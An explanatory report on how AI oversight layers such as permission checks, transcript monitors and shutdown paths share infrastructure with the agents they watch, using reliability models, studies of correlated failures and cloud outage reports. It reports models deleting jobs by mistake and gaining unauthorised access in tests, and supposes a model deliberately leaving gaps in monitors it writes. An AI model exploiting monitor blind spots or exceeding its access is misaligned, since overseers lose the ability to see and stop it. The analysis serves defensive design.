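# AI oversight that runs on the infrastructure it monitors: failure, independence and safe replacement

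## What are the oversight layers of an AI system, and what do they run on?

AI oversight means watching what an AI system does, limiting what it may do and stopping it when something goes wrong. People do some of this work and software does much of the rest. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe the human share as a deliberate activity with two parts, monitoring and intervention. They say overseers can intervene only if they recognise that action is needed and have the control to carry it out.

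Oversight of an AI system depends on ordinary equipment. A monitor is a program on a server, an alert is a message on a network, and a stop command needs a working login. These often use the same power supply, servers, network and login system as the AI system. Gaube and colleagues list complete breakdown during a power outage among the failures that people propose human oversight to guard against, but the same outage can black out the overseers' screens. Engineers call a resource that both sides need a shared dependency. When one event, such as the loss of that resource, disables several components, they call it a common-cause failure. There is still little direct evidence from AI systems, and most of what engineers know about the problem comes from cloud computing, chemical plants, nuclear power and vehicles.

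An oversight layer is any component that watches an AI system, limits what it may do or stops it. Gaube and colleagues use the term more broadly, for the people, technology and organisation that together oversee a task. A monitor reads the system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks some of them. A supervisor is a person or program with authority to approve, restrict or redirect the system. A shutdown mechanism halts the system by ending a process or cutting the power. The layers and the system's access controls (the keys, logins and network rules that decide who can reach what) together form the control stack.

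### One action, followed through

Suppose a company runs an AI coding agent, a language model that can use tools to read files, edit code and run commands. The agent runs in the company's computing cluster, a group of networked servers with software that distributes jobs among them. An engineer asks the agent to find out why the nightly tests keep stalling. The agent reads some logs, concludes that forty dead jobs are still occupying the machines, and asks to run a command that would delete them.

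The request first goes through a permission check, in which the software around the model compares the command with an allowlist of commands the agent may run without asking. The allowlist includes listing jobs but not deleting them, so the software holds the command until the engineer, or an automated classifier in the engineer's place, approves it. Suppose the engineer approves it because it is late and the explanation sounds right. The software then runs the command inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and machines the agent can touch. The command carries a credential, a digital key that identifies whose authority it is run under. The cluster checks the key and deletes the jobs.

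Meanwhile, a logging service copies the request, the model's written reasoning, the command and its result into storage. Minutes or hours later, a monitor, typically another language model, reads that transcript and scores it. Transcripts with high scores go to a human reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the "dead" jobs were another team's live experiments, the company can restore them and narrow the agent's permissions. It can also shut the agent down by ending its session, revoking its credential or, at the extreme, disconnecting the machine.

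A warning can get lost even when no server fails. Anthropic reported in its April 2026 alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had twice mass-deleted cluster jobs by mistake. The first stage of the monitoring pipeline flagged both incidents, but the second stage, which sorts the flags, passed neither on to a researcher, probably because Anthropic had designed it to look for more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

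### Before the act and after it

The permission check is a before-the-act monitor, which must approve an action before it runs. This slows every action, and a false alarm stops legitimate work. The transcript monitor is an after-the-act monitor, which developers call "asynchronous" or "offline". It reads what has already happened, so it slows nothing down and can review a whole session, but by then the jobs are gone. In the same April document, Anthropic calls asynchronous monitoring unsuitable for actions that can't be undone.

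Anthropic uses both kinds. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) followed incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company acknowledged there that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. After the incidents, its engineers built a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A modified version now runs in some of the environments where models learn by trial and reward. Over the same month, the company extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

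The April document describes an offline pipeline with two monitors. The first, built on Claude Opus 4.6, reads only what the agent writes and covers every output with extended reasoning from the most common agent software. The second also reads the prompts, and samples 25 percent of the exchanges in which an agent on that software used a tool to act. A further stage discards 95 percent of the second monitor's flags, and about thirty summaries a week then reach a researcher. Elsewhere, the same document puts manual review at around fifty trajectories a week. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a second-hand summary on the blog ai.rud.is, lists the same 25 percent rate four months later, with a newer model as the monitor.

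The April document describes sandboxes or classifiers that block actions by the most autonomous internal agents. Anthropic had not tested either against the document's risk scenarios, and thought the model could probably get past at least one of these controls. In April, there was therefore less evidence for this layer than for the one that acts too late to prevent anything.

The public products also have both kinds. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists real-time classifier guards and offline monitoring among the protections against chemical and biological misuse.

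OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a whole session as it develops. Limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed failures that the company's tests missed, so OpenAI suspended access and added the monitor before restoring it. According to OpenAI, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. A pause can prevent the next action but can't undo earlier ones.

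The two kinds of monitor also fail differently. When a before-the-act monitor goes down, the software must either let the next action through without approval (fail-open) or refuse it (fail-closed). Somebody will quickly notice a refusal. When an after-the-act monitor goes down, the agent keeps working at full speed. The only symptom is that no alerts come in, which also happens when a working monitor finds nothing to flag.

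### What each layer needs

The table lists what each part of the running example needs to work. The entries follow from each part's job in the example, so a real company's cluster will differ in places. "Shared" marks a resource that the agent also needs. The name lookup in the third row is the domain name system (DNS), which turns a machine's name into its numerical network address.

| Resource | Agent | Permission check | Before-the-act monitor | Logging | After-the-act monitor | Human review | Shutdown command |
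|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power (shared) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Compute (shared) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Network and DNS (shared) | yes | if it runs elsewhere | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Login and credentials (shared) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Configuration (shared) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Model serving (shared) | yes | if a model decides | usually | no | yes | for summaries | no |
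| Log storage | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Staff | no | for some approvals | to follow up alerts | no | no | yes | usually |

Model serving means the machines and software that run the language models. Configuration covers the allowlist, the sandbox rules, the share of traffic that a monitor samples, and the score at which it raises an alarm. The staff row includes whatever staff use to reach one another. At Anthropic, employees report strange model behaviour on the company's internal Slack, a workplace chat service. According to the April document, they also talk in person and could move to another messaging service if someone interfered with Slack.

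Six of the eight rows are shared, but a shared failure isn't always dangerous. If the whole cluster loses power, the agent stops along with its monitors and can't delete anything. A fault is more dangerous when it disables the monitors but leaves the agent running. If name lookup fails, for example, the agent keeps working over the connection it already has open to its machine, but the monitor can't find the log store, because it looks up the address for each new batch. A fault in log storage affects the agent even less, because three of the layers need the logs and the agent doesn't. How much protection a company loses depends on how often such faults occur and how many layers each one affects.

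Security measures can add to the unevenness. Anthropic's listed controls include one that requires privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, and another that rejects operations on sensitive resources when the request comes from outside approved network locations. Both are sound defences against stolen credentials. But unless the company keeps a separate emergency path, an administrator who needs to intervene during a login outage could be locked out within the hour, and one who tries from an unapproved network would be blocked. Programs that are already running may not need to log in again.

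### How a system outlives its administrators' control

Engineers deliberately separate large computing systems into two parts, the control plane and the data plane. The control plane administers the system. It takes instructions from administrators, decides which machine runs which job, and starts and stops things. The data plane does the work. On a cluster, it consists of the jobs and the machines that run them.

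The separation exists so that a fault in administration doesn't interrupt service. In Kubernetes, a widely used open-source program for managing clusters, each machine runs a local program that manages that machine's jobs. If the machine loses contact with the central server, the local program keeps the jobs running, but an order to delete one has to wait until contact returns. This works well for a shop's website, because customers can keep buying while engineers repair the control plane.

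The same design is a drawback when the workload is an AI agent. The agent's process runs in the data plane, but the ordinary stop command travels through the control plane. If the control plane fails, an engineer who types the command gets an error message. The agent can't start new jobs on the cluster, but it can continue its current work, such as editing files, for as long as its credential is valid and it can reach the servers that run its model. Someone who can get to the switch can still cut the network or the power, because neither action depends on the control plane.

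### A laboratory rebuilt from public documents

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) tried to map the whole control stack of a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They reconstructed the controls from developers' safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards (the technical documents that accompany a model's release), as well as from legislation and research, and filled the remaining gaps with assumptions. They did not observe any laboratory, and they warn against reading the reconstruction as a claim about any particular developer.

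They applied three methods of safety analysis to this imaginary company. All three look for hazards in how parts interact, whereas older techniques look for parts that break. In Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), analysts check a document describing how an organisation is meant to work for missing pieces. No developer publishes such a document, so the researchers wrote one from their sources and found about fifty gaps and inconsistencies. The public record names an officer who can widen a model's deployment, but nobody with the authority to narrow it or to pause, restrict or reroute the model. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that such people may well exist inside the companies.

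Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the controllers, here the safety team, the software engineer and the agent, and examines how each of their commands could become unsafe by being absent, wrong or badly timed, such as a kill command that arrives after the damage. With a language model's help, Carlucci and colleagues generated about 250 detailed scenarios and condensed them into a few dozen types. Several are infrastructure failures that would fit the running example: the path between the controller and the agent is broken; an administrator withdraws a permission, but the agent keeps its old powers through a credential issued earlier; or someone terminates the agent, but the processes it started keep running. Earlier in the analysis, they listed the hazardous states of the whole system and turned each into a constraint, a statement of what must not happen. One constraint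 is that the deployment must never create dependencies that prevent an emergency shutdown. If such a dependency is found, the company must restore the ability to shut down before the agent may continue with safety-relevant actions.

The third method bears most directly on shared infrastructure. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) treats an organisation as a set of functions, each of which supplies something that others use, and traces how ordinary variation in one function spreads to the others. The model has six functions. Four make up the daily work, in which a developer sets tasks, the agent writes and runs code, a gate of tests and reviewers admits the code, and a monitoring team watches. The other two are background functions. One provides the infrastructure that both the agent and its monitoring use, and the other sets policy that shapes all four daily functions.

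Carlucci and colleagues emphasize the policy function. They argue that over months, people grant exceptions, retire monitoring rules that never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressures, so the safeguards loosen together and a problem that one layer would once have caught passes through every layer. This can happen without any machine failing, and it belongs in the configuration row of the table above.

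The researchers say much less about the infrastructure function. In their model, the platform engineering team supplies both the agent's computing power, files and network access and the monitors' detection and logging systems. The model doesn't specify whether these run on the same machines. It also treats infrastructure as stable for the length of a coding task, and it omits conditions that normally hold but fail in an outage, such as a developer being able to log in or a monitoring model being up. The researchers drafted a pattern in which the control infrastructure itself degrades, but dropped it because it reduced to standard software quality management. That may correctly describe whose job the repair is, but it is a weaker reason to exclude the pattern, because a monitor that is down isn't monitoring, regardless of which team has to repair it.

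Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that FRAM was also built for observing people at work, while they had only published accounts of how the work is supposed to go. They add that other analysts would probably draw a different structure from the same sources, and they don't rank their hazards by likelihood or severity because the operational data are not public. Each company would therefore need to check their finding of a shared supplier against its own wiring, network maps and login systems.

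## How much protection is lost when oversight layers share a dependency?

Companies stack oversight layers because each one misses things. Suppose the before-the-act monitor in the running example fails on one dangerous action in a hundred, because it is down or misjudges the action, and the after-the-act monitor fails equally often. A dangerous action goes unnoticed only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the second monitor still catches 99 of every 100 actions that the first missed, so the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. A third independent monitor of the same quality would reduce that to one in a million.

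### The beta-factor model

Shared dependencies spoil this multiplication. The beta-factor model, a simple tool from reliability engineering, estimates by how much. It divides each layer's failures into two groups. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that strike every layer at once, such as the loss of a shared login system, and the rest strike one layer alone. If each layer fails with probability q, two layers fail together with a probability of about

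((1 − β)q)² + βq

The squared term is the chance that two separate faults coincide, and βq is the chance of a shared fault. With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the sum is (0.009)² + 0.001, or about 0.00108. This is nearly eleven times the 0.0001 expected if the layers failed independently, and the shared fault accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total.

| β | Two layers both fail | Three layers all fail |
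|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.00108 | 0.00100 |
| 0.2 | 0.00206 | 0.00200 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At β = 0.1, adding a third monitor gives almost no extra protection, because it lowers the joint failure probability only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Keeping two monitors and reducing β to 0.01 lowers it to 0.0002, about a fifth of the probability with three monitors at β = 0.1.

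These inputs are illustrative and don't come from any AI company's records. A company could estimate its own β by counting how many of its past monitor failures also took down another layer, excluding faults that also stopped the agent. The model also crudely assumes that a shared fault disables every layer. Losing the log store, for example, leaves the permission check working, so in practice each pair of layers has its own β.

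### When danger and outage coincide

The beta-factor calculation assumes that dangerous actions are equally likely at any moment. Suppose a monitor is available 99.9 percent of the time, so it is down for about nine hours a year. If an agent attempts 1,000 dangerous actions at random times, the monitor misses about one because of an outage. If a fifth of the actions occur during outages, it misses 200, even though its availability is still 99.9 percent. The number of misses depends on the share of dangerous actions that occur during outages, which uptime records don't measure.

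Assuming that a fifth of dangerous actions happen during outages is extreme. They would have to be about 250 times as frequent per hour during an outage as at other times. If they were ten times as frequent, the monitor would miss about ten in 1,000. These figures are also illustrative.

An outage that disables oversight may also make a coding agent somewhat more likely to take risky actions. Suppose a network fault cuts off both the log store and the service that reports whether jobs are running. Forty live jobs look dead to the agent. Its status request fails, so it retries, perhaps hundreds of times, and then looks for a workaround. It might connect through another machine, restart a service that appears stuck, or clear away the jobs that don't respond. Each step is a sensible attempt to finish the task, but nobody considered these conditions when setting the agent's permissions. An engineer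 may also widen those permissions during the outage so that the agent can help with the repair.

This argument is based on how such agents work, with no measurements to support it, and the effect could run the other way. An agent that loses its connection to the model servers does nothing, so risk is lowest during that kind of outage.

Shared faults and a tendency for dangerous actions to occur during outages make each other worse. In the beta-factor example, a shared fault disables both monitors with probability 0.001. If that means both are down 0.1 percent of the time, and a fifth of the dangerous actions occur in that window, about 200 in 1,000 get past both monitors. With only one monitor, about 207 would. The second monitor therefore adds almost nothing, although it would make the company a hundred times safer if the monitors failed independently of each other and of when dangerous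 actions occur.

### Separately written programs that failed together

Two monitors can also fail together while every server is running, if their builders made the same mistake. Software engineers studied this problem in N-version programming, in which separate teams write a program from the same specification and the versions run side by side and vote on the output. The method relies on separate teams making different mistakes. Airbus used two separately written programs in the flap controls of the A310, and Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, where a disagreement between them turned the lights red.

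*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) statistically tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities, instructed not to discuss the work with one another, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the screening wouldn't filter out faults the programs shared. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and recorded a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference version.

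Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than one input in a hundred. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Drawing programs from different universities didn't prevent shared faults, since the common faults the researchers first examined all involved programs from both. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but rounding can make the results differ in borderline cases. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes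 in the same places.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes the critics at length. They called the work of the students in the experiment a "casual programming process" and conjectured that disciplined development would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, with only one pair of identical faults among the 82 found before acceptance.

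Knight and Leveson replied that the relevant question is whether programs fail on the same input. Different faults in two programs can cause this, and the six-program study had not tested for it. They added that a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had since also found dependent failures. The reply is one side's account, but none of the critics' passages quoted in it contains a statistical test of independence.

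Redundancy still helped a good deal. According to figures in the reply, a single student program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, but the resulting rate was about 40 times the one per million or so expected from the individual rates if the failures had been independent.

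Whether testing can establish independence depends on how reliable the system has to be. In commercial aviation, the target for critical systems is at most one failure per billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that no experiment could justify assuming independence in that range. The monitors in the worked example are far less reliable, which makes them easier to test. Out of 10,000 staged dangerous actions, two independent monitors would both miss about one, and two with β = 0.1 would both miss about eleven. A company could run that test, but to include outages it would have to stage those too.

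### Monitors that think like the agent

AI monitors are often language models from the same developer as the agent, as in Anthropic's April pipeline. Research on whether such models make the same mistakes has used quizzes, grading and programming tasks, so it provides only indirect evidence about monitoring.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that better models may not solve the problem. When models graded other models, they inflated the scores of weaker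 ones because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They were especially lenient towards models from their own company.

A monitor could approve an agent's mistake in the same way. If it also wrongly classifies the forty jobs as dead, it has no basis for flagging the agent's deletion of them.

Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They concluded that the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), also gives about 3.5. By that formula, a panel of any size with the same average correlation is equivalent to fewer than five independent judges.

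For rare failures, a correlation can be used nearly interchangeably with β. If two monitors each fail with probability 0.01 and their failures have a correlation of 0.21, they would fail together with a probability of about 0.0022, which is 22 times the probability if their failures were independent. This estimate is rough because the 0.21 comes from judging tasks and may not hold for rare misses of dangerous actions.

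Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with two products of a different type, called decision models, and reports that the two types make correlated errors. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort, and combining the two types in a cascade brought only small gains. The paper acknowledges that two products are too few to represent all decision models.

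In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's missile specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many contained the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

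Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program that had caused more than half of all the failures, though Ron and colleagues present the result as strong evidence for the method. When two programs in a trio make the same mistake, they outvote the correct one, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

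The other study compared the gain from voting with the gain expected if failures were independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. Voting among three programs achieved 43 percent of the gain expected under independence, and voting among five achieved 44 percent. When all the programs came from one model, the figures dropped to 27 and 24 percent. Varying prompt style made almost no difference, and failures coincided more on edge cases than on routine inputs.

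If monitors behave like these programs, using the agent's own model with a new prompt as a monitor provides little independence. Using a different model provides some, but less in the unusual cases where a monitor matters most.

### AI that writes its successors' monitors

AI can also become a shared dependency through the code it writes. Six outside specialists reviewed Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. Their report, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), identifies a "circularity" in the company's use of AI to build, evaluate and interpret the safety systems meant to constrain AI. One model helps write the monitoring, logging and access rules, and any gaps it leaves are still there when a later model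 works under them.

One version of the argument assumes a model that leaves such gaps on purpose. The reviewers rate its plausibility as low to moderate, but rising. In the other version, which requires no bad intent, engineers first delegate low-risk coding, then more important work as the results prove good, until nobody understands the system well enough to notice that something has gone wrong. Barrett and colleagues consider this "highly plausible" without robust oversight. They had little contact with the company and developed both pathways through brainstorming and elaboration, so both are hypothetical.

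Suppose a model writes the program that passes transcripts to the monitor, and a harmless-looking bug makes the program drop very long sessions. The same model writes the tests and overlooks long sessions there too, so the tests miss the bug. The monitor never receives the sessions in which an agent had the most time to go wrong.

Human programmers have a similar weakness. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They thought that people who write tests probably overlook the same cases as people who write programs. Carlucci and colleagues describe how the problem can grow in a company that uses a coding agent. The agent's code, tests and documentation enter the codebase, and the agent reads them as background for its next task. Over months, any systematic bias in the agent can become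 built into the tests that should catch it. In the beta-factor model, this raises β even if the servers and network stay the same.

### Is this just ordinary software quality?

Carlucci and colleagues nevertheless left the degradation of control infrastructure to standard software quality management. There is a good case for that, since operations teams keep servers running and add backups every day, and a monitoring service needs much the same care as a payment service. FRAM is also poorly suited to studying a crashed monitor, because it traces ordinary variation rather than breakdowns. Their definition of loss of control still includes ordinary software problems that plausibly weaken people's ability to constrain, audit or halt what the AI changes.

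The beta-factor calculation partly supports the view that ordinary quality work can make up for a shared dependency. Such work lowers q, the failure probability of each layer. If engineers reduce q from 0.01 to 0.001 in both monitors and β stays at 0.1, the chance that both fail drops to about 0.0001, the same as for two independent monitors at the original quality. This requires a tenfold improvement in every layer.

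But separate records for each component don't reveal β. If two monitors each fail one percent of the time, each one's record shows the same failure rate whether they fail together or at different times. Good operations teams do trace shared dependencies, and the objection is largely right where they do so across the whole control stack. It is weaker where different teams run the monitor and the login system and nobody is responsible for the combination.

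Timing is harder for ordinary quality management to deal with. Suppose engineers raise the monitor's availability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, while dangerous actions remain 250 times as frequent during outages. The monitor then misses about 24 of every 1,000 dangerous actions instead of 200, but a manager who reads only the availability figure would expect one miss in 10,000. Online shops have a similar problem, because an outage on the busiest day of the year costs them the most, but they can count their customers. An AI company would need to know what its agents did while the monitor was down, and the same fault may have left it without logs.

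The company could also pause the agent whenever the monitor is down. If the pause is immediate, it prevents every miss caused by an outage, even if the monitor's availability doesn't improve. A conventional software quality team is unlikely to propose this, because its job is usually to keep services running.

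## What has happened when monitoring and recovery tools failed together with the system?

Cloud companies sometimes publish detailed reports after serious outages. These reports, one of which comes from an AI company, are the best public record of what engineers can still see and do when a fault stops a service and also affects their own tools.

### OpenAI, 11 December 2024

According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the outage began when the company rolled out a new telemetry service, a program that collects measurements of how a system is running. OpenAI ran hundreds of Kubernetes clusters and wanted a clearer view of their control planes.

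On every machine, the new service sent resource-intensive requests to the cluster's API servers, the part of the control plane that handles commands and queries about the cluster. A larger cluster has more machines sending requests, and each request also takes more work to answer, so doubling the size of a cluster would roughly quadruple the load. *Breaking down OpenAI's outage* (Mauskop, 2024) describes a common reason why each request takes more work. Kubernetes doesn't index its records by machine, so a query for the jobs running on one machine can force the database to list every job in the cluster and then filter the list.

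OpenAI's engineers had tested the service on a staging cluster the day before and found no problem because the cluster was too small. They had also checked how much memory and processing power the service would use, but not how much load it would put on the API servers.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:23 pm | Engineers merge the change, which starts the rollout |
| 2:51 to 3:20 pm | The rollout reaches all clusters |
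| 3:13 pm | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Customers begin to have minor problems, and engineers identify the cause |
| 3:27 pm | Engineers start moving traffic away from the affected clusters |
| 3:40 pm | The effect on customers peaks |
| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 pm | The last cluster recovers |

The damage was slow to appear because each machine kept a cache of recent DNS answers, so programs could still reach each other after the control plane failed. The cached answers expired over about 20 minutes. The rollout continued during that time because the services still looked healthy and it did not check enough of the health of the clusters. According to OpenAI's timeline, it was still reaching new clusters four minutes after engineers had identified the cause. When the caches expired, all the machines queried the DNS servers, which put even more load on the control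 plane.

Mauskop, an engineer at the hosting company Render, argues that a DNS server needs the control plane to start, but can answer from memory once it is running. He suspects that OpenAI's DNS servers shared machines with the control plane and had to restart during the outage. Render's own DNS servers shared machines with its control plane during an incident in January 2022, and Render afterwards moved them to other machines. When a telemetry service overloaded several of Render's control planes in May 2024, customers' programs kept running. Mauskop inferred the cause of OpenAI's outage from its report, but Render's two incidents show that where the DNS servers run can make a large difference.

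Unlike the grid operators whose alarms failed in the 2003 North American blackout, OpenAI's engineers had a warning three minutes before customers noticed anything, and three minutes later they knew the cause. They also knew they had to remove the telemetry service, but this required sending a command to the control plane, which was too overloaded to process it. OpenAI calls this the "locked out effect". It is less clear how long the fault had existed before the warning, because the report's timeline has the rollout starting at 2:51, while another passage puts the deployment at 3:12.

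The engineers tried three remedies at once. They made clusters smaller so that fewer machines were sending requests. They blocked network access to the administrative interface, which stopped new requests and gave the API servers time to recover. They also added API server capacity to work through the requests already waiting. These measures eventually restored enough control to remove the service. The first cluster recovered 80 minutes after the engineers identified the cause, and the last recovered more than four hours after. Some clusters remained slow even then, because many programs were restarting and downloading what they needed at the same time.

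OpenAI promised five changes:

1. Infrastructure changes would roll out in stages, with continuous checks on the control plane as well as on services.
2. Engineers would deliberately cause faults in tests, including a lost control plane and a bad rollout.
3. "Break-glass" access, an emergency route for use when the normal one fails, would let engineers reach the API servers in any circumstances.
4. The data plane would no longer depend on the control plane for important work.
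5. Clusters would start up faster, with better caching, limits on requests, and regular drills in which engineers replace a whole cluster.

For a company that runs AI agents, the third change, break-glass access, makes it easier to stop an agent during an outage, but the fourth, separating the control and data planes, helps the agent keep running. In December 2024, the fault that locked the engineers out also stopped much of the work on the clusters, which better separation would have kept running. A company that makes the fourth change before the third would therefore lengthen the time an agent can run while engineers are unable to reach it.

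Emergency access to one component doesn't cover the others. On the night of 9 June 2025, a routine operating system update cut the network connections of many of the GPU servers that run OpenAI's models. OpenAI says that alerts fired immediately, but that it had no emergency tool for restoring the connections. Its engineers had to reinstall the servers' software, and full recovery took more than fifteen hours. Six months earlier, OpenAI had promised emergency access to its API servers, so the lack of a tool for the GPU servers didn't necessarily break that promise.

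### Facebook, October 2021

During the outage of 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers lost their remote access and many of their diagnostic tools. According to Facebook (2021), the outage began during routine maintenance, with a command meant to measure capacity on the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. Facebook had an audit tool that checks such commands before they run, much like the permission check on a coding agent, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

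A second safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers stop announcing their addresses to the internet when they can't reach the data centres, because that normally indicates a bad connection. This works well when one site has a fault, but with the whole backbone down, every site stopped announcing at once. The DNS servers were still running, but nobody could reach them, so the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook.

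The loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools that engineers use to investigate outages. Engineers also lost both their normal access to the data centres and out-of-band access, the separate management path that should have remained. Facebook doesn't explain why out-of-band access failed. *FB Outage AAR I* (Metz, 2021), a post on a mailing list for network engineers, offers an outsider's unconfirmed guess that staff had relied on DNS to find the addresses of the out-of-band equipment. If so, the backup path shared a dependency with the path it was supposed to replace.

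Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down by making the buildings hard to enter and the machines hard to modify, even with physical access. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that the outage lasted seven hours, and that employees were locked out of their offices and couldn't use the company's security login. The lockouts and the login problem do not appear in Facebook's own account.

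Once the backbone was working again, the engineers brought services back gradually, because a sudden jump of tens of megawatts in power use could have caused new failures. They had practised this in "storm" drills, in which Facebook takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but the company had never run a drill for losing the entire backbone.

Facebook argues that the daily protection from its security measures is worth a slower recovery from a rare event. This is reasonable for a social network, which does nothing while it is down, but less so for a company whose AI agents keep running while its engineers try to regain access to the building.

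### Google Cloud and AWS: finding the fault without the usual tools

OpenAI's engineers found the cause three minutes after the alert. Google's engineers took more than an hour in June 2019 because the outage had also degraded their diagnostic tools.

Google Cloud (2019) traces that outage to two wrong settings and a software bug. Together they allowed an automated maintenance program to shut down the network's control plane in several locations at once, at 11:45 am Pacific time on 2 June. Google had designed the network to "fail static", meaning it keeps running for a while without its control plane. It did so for a few minutes, but then the routes between some locations disappeared and the network lost much of its capacity.

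An alert reached engineers within two minutes, but their debugging tools had to compete with other traffic for the remaining network capacity. The congestion also made it hard for Google to work out which customers were affected and to tell them. For one service, which connects customers' own networks to Google's, the monitoring figures were so inconsistent that Google could only estimate the losses afterwards.

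Google had fallbacks, but they took time. Engineers travelled to secure facilities built to withstand catastrophic failures, which seem to have served a similar purpose to out-of-band access, though Google doesn't call them that. Staff also lowered the priority of less important traffic to relieve the congestion. The engineers established the cause at 1:01 pm and halted the maintenance program. They then found that the control plane had lost its configuration data when it shut down, so they had to rebuild the data and distribute it again. Capacity began to return at 3:19 pm, and service was fully restored at 4:10 pm.

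Afterwards, Google decided to store the configuration at each location, which it expected to make recovery about ten times faster. An AI company has a similar reason to store a monitor's configuration locally, because a monitor that restarts without its alarm threshold or sampling rate may run without monitoring properly.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had separated its tools further from its customers' work. According to AWS (2021), customers' programs run on a main network, while monitoring, internal DNS, authorisation and parts of the control plane run on an internal one. At 7:30 am Pacific time on 7 December 2021, an automated attempt to add capacity in the Northern Virginia region caused a surge of connections that overwhelmed the devices joining the two networks. Programs retried failed requests, but a hidden flaw kept them from waiting long enough between attempts,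 so the congestion persisted.

AWS's operators immediately lost their real-time monitoring data. They found DNS errors in the logs and by 9:28 am had moved the internal DNS traffic to other paths. This fixed the DNS errors but not the congestion, and the monitoring data was still missing. The operators then moved the heaviest traffic to separate devices, switched off some demanding services and added network capacity. Progress was slow partly because the systems they use to deploy changes also ran on the congested internal network, and partly because they were being careful while most customers' programs were still working. The network devices fully recovered at 2:22 pm. AWS doesn't mention out-of-band access.

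AWS's public status page also failed to switch over to its standby region, and the company couldn't update it until 8:22 am. Customers had trouble opening support cases for almost seven hours. Even with two networks and deliberately generous capacity between them, AWS's monitoring, repair and support tools were all exposed to one fault at the boundary.

Of the four outages, this one comes closest to the situation that matters most for AI oversight, in which a system keeps working after people lose control of it. Virtual machines that customers had already started kept running, but customers had trouble logging in to the management console and listing their machines. Their monitoring data arrived late, and a small part of it was never recorded. An AI agent on one of those machines could have kept working while its owner struggled to see what it was doing. AWS doesn't say whether commands to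 stop a machine also failed.

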